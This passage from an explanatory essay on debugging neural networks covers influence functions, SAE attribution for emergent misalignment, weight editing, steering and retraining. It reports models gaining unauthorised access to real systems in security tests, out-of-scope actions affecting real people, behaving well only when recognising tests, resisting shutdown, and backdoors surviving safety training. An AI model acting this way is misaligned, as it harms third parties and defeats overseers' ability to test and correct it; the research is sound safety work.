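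The first half of the fifth assumption therefore holds in a weaker form. An answer often depends mainly on a tiny fraction of the network, but that is still usually dozens or hundreds of neurons on several routes, and which ones a developer finds depends on which runs are compared. The best evidence comes from easy cases, in which the right and wrong answers differ by one word and researchers can write a matching prompt. A flattering reply has no single word to trace, and it is much harder to define a good run to compare it with.

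Training may also affect how concentrated the causes of an output are. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes OpenAI models trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This let the researchers isolate small, understandable circuits for simple tasks, and they hope eventually to train a moderate-sized model that people can understand completely. Today's large models have no such restriction, and a developer who traces one of their answers should expect a list of contributors with no clear cutoff.

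## Finding and repairing the cause of unwanted behaviour

A developer who has traced an answer to a few hundred neurons still has to decide what to change. In `remove_html_markup`, the line that produced the first wrong value was also the programmer's mistake, so finding it and fixing it were nearly the same job. In a network, gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the training data or, in later stages of training, to raise the reward, the score that a person or program gives each reply. If a model flatters its users because graders preferred flattering replies, the mistake was in the grading.

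### Why the weights don't identify their cause

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts w for every input. Training minimizes the average of (w − y)² over the training examples y. Training on the examples 3 and 5 gives w = 4, and so does training on 1 and 7. Someone who reads w knows everything the model will do but can't tell which examples produced it. The same repair can also have different effects, since removing the larger example and retraining gives w = 3 in the first case and w = 1 in the second.

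Researchers use influence functions to estimate the effect of removing a training example without training again. For this model the estimate is:

change in w ≈ slope of the loss on y / (number of examples × curvature of the loss)

For the example 5, the slope is 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 and the curvature is 2, so the estimate is −2 / (2 × 2) = −0.5. The true change is −1. The estimate is poor because there are only two examples. With a hundred, it would be within about 1% of the true change.

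*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied a version of this to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence on a typical reply was spread over many training texts, and the model had not simply copied a handful of them. A developer looking for the document that caused an unwanted behaviour will therefore often find many documents that each contributed a little.

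### A model trained on bad health advice

Sometimes developers know which data caused a fault but not what the data changed inside the model. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model further on a narrow kind of bad example can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) investigated such a model at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. After learning to give inaccurate health information, the model also gave misaligned answers to other questions.

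In an earlier method, OpenAI researchers compared the model with a well-behaved one and picked out the SAE features whose activations differed most. They then steered with each feature and had another model grade the replies. But a feature's activations can change a lot in training without causing the behaviour, and a developer doesn't always have a well-behaved model to compare with.

The new method needs only the faulty model. Because the software picks tokens at random, the same prompt sometimes led to a good reply and sometimes to a misaligned one. The researchers collected 35 such pairs. For each feature, they then estimated how much its activity on the prompt had contributed to a reply:

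δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation at one token of the prompt, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The slope g measures how the loss on the reply changes with the activation. If a feature is 2 above its average, and each extra unit lowers the loss on the misaligned reply by 0.5, then δ is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Returning the feature to its average would raise that loss by about 1 and make the reply less likely. If each extra unit raises the loss on the good reply by 0.1, δ for that reply is −0.2. The feature's score for this token is the difference, 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2. The researchers averaged the scores over tokens and pairs and kept the 100 highest-scoring features.

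A breakpoint at the end of the prompt would not have helped here, because both replies follow the same prompt. The activations at that point are identical apart from rounding, and only the slopes differ. Using the slopes also saves a lot of computation, because the team's SAE typically has 2 million features.

Many of the top features had readouts such as "fraudulent", "immoral" and "hacker". Suppressing some of them made the faulty model behave better, and adding some of them to a separate, well-behaved model made it behave worse. Fewer of the 100 features chosen by the earlier method had either effect.

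In a second case, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. This is close to flattery, for which it had been hard to define a good run for comparison. Dupre la Tour and Mossing again sampled the same prompts repeatedly to get good runs, which gave them 148 pairs. The highest-scoring feature was the same as in the health case. It was most active on heated political argument, and its readout included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

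These experiments are good evidence that the "provocative" feature can produce both faults. They are weaker evidence that it is the main cause when nobody is steering the model, because many other features also had an effect and the scores rely on a straight-line approximation. The method also depends on a person or, as here, a grading model recognising bad replies. It remains unexplained why inaccurate health advice strengthens a feature for inflammatory rhetoric, though a developer could suppress the feature without knowing the reason.

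### Four security incidents

Investigating a model in real use is harder, because nobody planted the fault. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic first found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

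The incidents had both kinds of cause found in neural network debugging, ordinary engineering mistakes and learned behaviour. An engineer could find and correct the misconfiguration, but it doesn't explain why the models acted as they did once they were connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and a later one to two learned tendencies: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

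The investigators next tried to reproduce the behaviour in simulated environments. Claude Mythos 5, the model in one of the incidents, did much worse than other models on tests of biased reasoning and recklessness. They then searched the model's training for the source of the biased reasoning, but Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Biased reasoning had become less common across its released models over time, and the company suspects that newer training environments are responsible.

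This is a reasonable guess, but successive models differ in many ways besides their training environments. Testing it by Zeller's method would require repeating a large model's full training run with the old environments and comparing the two models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with the same model, in a test where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. AISI (2026) improved its containment and monitoring before publishing its analysis of the model's behaviour. It argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Such containment works even when nobody knows the cause of the behaviour, so it is the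 most dependable response during an inquiry.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A developer often has a copy of the model from before the training that went wrong. Comparing it with the current model shows how the parameters changed, though not what their values should be. In the one-parameter model, w = 4 reveals little about the data, but if further training moves w from 4 to 6, the new examples must have been above 4 on average.

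Researchers can compare a finetuned model with the original by its SAE features, in *stage-wise* comparisons, or more simply by its activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts the original model's activations from the finetuned model's on the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference back to the model's activations makes it write text that resembles the finetuning data, even though the random text was unrelated to that data. The parameters can therefore hold evidence of what the model was trained on, at least when the training was narrow. In the same work, mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data removed most of the trace, so the method would probably do worse on a normal training run with many kinds of data.

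Shone and Dunlap made the comparison neuron by neuron. This works because finetuning mostly leaves neurons where they were, as Sweeney found for the coordinates of the residual stream. They used models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. Others had emergent misalignment, or had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, in which a model learns the trait from another model's output that has no visible connection to it.

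The finetuned models largely reused functions that their neurons had acquired in earlier training, so a label written for a neuron in the original model is likely to remain useful to an auditor. Shone and Dunlap built auditing methods that search only the weights for the hidden behaviour, so an auditor doesn't have to guess a backdoor's trigger before starting.

An auditor without the original model has fewer options. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model using the text descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data. In all these tests, researchers knew that there was something to find and could check the answer, but the Anthropic inquiry had neither advantage.

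### Editing a fact in the weights

Changing a few weights by hand is the repair most like correcting a line of code. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the study that used noise to locate facts in GPT-2 XL, also introduced ROME, a well-known method for making such changes.

Suppose a developer wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. At the end of the tower's name, the neurons in one MLP block have activations k\*, and the block's output matrix W turns them into Wk\*, which the block adds to the residual stream. ROME searches for an output v\* that would make the model answer "Rome", then changes W so that k\* produces it:

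new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C summarises which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. In the simplest case, where C has no effect and k\* has length 1, u equals k\*. Any other name with activations k then receives a share of the change equal to k\* · k. If the Eiffel Tower's activations are (1, 0) and the Louvre's are (0.6, 0.8), the Louvre receives 60% of the change, and the model's answer for its location may also shift towards Rome. A name with activations (0, 1) receives none. Using C to choose u gives smaller shares to activations that are common in ordinary text.

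In Meng and colleagues' own tests on GPT-2 XL, the new fact held for 96% of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the edited model preferred the correct answer to the inserted one 75% of the time, down from 78% before the edit.

Later tests found side effects that this benchmark missed. In *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found that a model gave the inserted answer far more often when they mentioned the edited subject before asking about something else. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found the opposite problem, in which facts that should have changed did not. For example, a model edited to learn that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that Lily-Rose Depp is Jack's sister, but edited models often failed to make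 such connections.

Knowing where a model recalls a fact also barely helps in choosing where to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced individual facts with Meng and colleagues' method, then edited the same facts at different layers. Some layers worked better than others in general, but the tracing result for a particular fact barely helped predict the best layer for editing it.

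An edit can work without correcting the original mechanism, as long as it outweighs that mechanism's effect. Similarly, a programmer could leave the missing brackets in `remove_html_markup` unfixed and add a line at the end that deletes any remaining tags. The output would improve, but the location of the new line wouldn't show where the bug was. The success of an edit is therefore weak evidence that a developer has found the cause.

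### Steering and retraining

A developer can also steer a model while it runs, without changing its weights. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. Nanda and colleagues report that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction using a single pair of contrasting prompts, which worked at least as well as using SAEs.

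The experiment gave the developers a more realistic estimate of how the model would behave outside a test, but it did not change the model's tendencies.

Steering can fail as a repair when several features lead to the same behaviour. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model trained to repeat a hateful sentence whenever its prompt contained a certain tag. They finetuned one SAE on different combinations of the original model, the altered model and their training texts, and looked for features that had changed direction. Adding one of these features triggered the behaviour without the tag, but setting it to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour. To do that, the researchers had to switch off between 10 and 200 related features together. A circuit behaves this way when either of two components is enough to produce the output, so a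 developer who tested only by adding the feature would have wrongly expected that switching it off would be enough.

Further training can repair a model without the developer having to locate the cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI restored good behaviour in an emergently misaligned model by training it on a few hundred good examples. For a fault that came from a small amount of bad data, further training takes less work than an investigation and is probably more thorough than an edit.

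Further training doesn't always remove the cause of unwanted behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to have backdoors, and standard safety training did not remove them. Shone and Dunlap studied unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested lowered the model's scores, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the repair was complete. But these methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through a mechanism similar to a backdoor.

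| Repair | What the developer needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the weights | the exact fact or step to change | related facts may change, or fail to change |
| Steer the activations | a direction for the unwanted property | other features may produce the same behaviour |
| Train further | what good replies look like | the old behaviour may survive out of sight |
| Train again on corrected data or rewards | which data or rewards caused the fault | the cost of another training run |

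The second half of the fifth assumption, that developers can repair a cause where they find it, therefore holds only in favourable cases, such as a single fact or the emoticon that Bushnaq and colleagues edited by hand. For most learned behaviour, changing the training data or the reward acts on the cause itself. The methods that need the least knowledge of the network's internals are also the most widely applicable, which has influenced what the large laboratories ask of interpretability research.

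### Two laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its move to "pragmatic interpretability" in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues had been disappointed by progress, including their own, towards reverse engineering whole networks. They said most existing tools struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models acting as agents and reasoning at length. They also said that self-repair made ablation results hard to interpret and that SAE reconstruction errors showed no sign of disappearing.

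Nanda and colleagues now start from a task with a measurable result, such as extracting a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. They try the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to more complicated ones only if those fail. In one investigation, they looked for the smallest prompt change that would stop a model from resisting shutdown. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but think it is better to build a dataset when researchers already know what they want to find.

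Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey gives practical reasons for it, including the security incidents, which created a need for investigators who can work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. As written reasoning becomes less informative, developers have a greater need for tools that read activations.

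Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. An investigator can check a suspicious description with another method, but a monitor that runs on every conversation has to act on many descriptions that nobody will check.

### The case for full explanations

Some researchers think the shift to a pragmatic approach is a mistake. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that research on a model's internals requires more resources than methods that use only its inputs and outputs, yet the pragmatic approach expects it to beat those methods on the same tasks. Researchers then keep whatever work improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. The critique gives natural language autoencoders as an example, because nobody can trace which part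 of an activation led to the description they produce.

One commenter on the Google DeepMind announcement on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, objected more generally, doubting that researchers can predict how a fundamental discovery will be used. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their work by its results within ten years. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both can be right about different discoveries, so we can't use the history of science to settle how a laboratory should divide its staff.

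A stronger reason to want a full explanation of a network is that it would at least let developers search for behaviour they hadn't thought of, even if they then had to go back to the training data to find out how the model had learned it. After adding the brackets to `remove_html_markup`, a programmer can read the rest of the function and check that it contains no second bug of the same kind. No partial tool allows this for a network. The test-awareness direction in Sonnet 4.5 was useful because somebody already suspected that the model recognised tests, and a probe for one hidden behaviour doesn't rule out another.

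Whether researchers can produce such an account depends partly on the dispute over neurons. Nanda and colleagues call full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and want it to continue, but they would judge it by its results on practical tasks. Cammarata is more hopeful. He argues that if a network's neurons are its basic parts, researchers don't first have to train a second network to untangle it, and AI agents can run the experiments in very large numbers. He reports similar findings in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but the detailed results of Tigges and colleagues are for a model with 35 billion.
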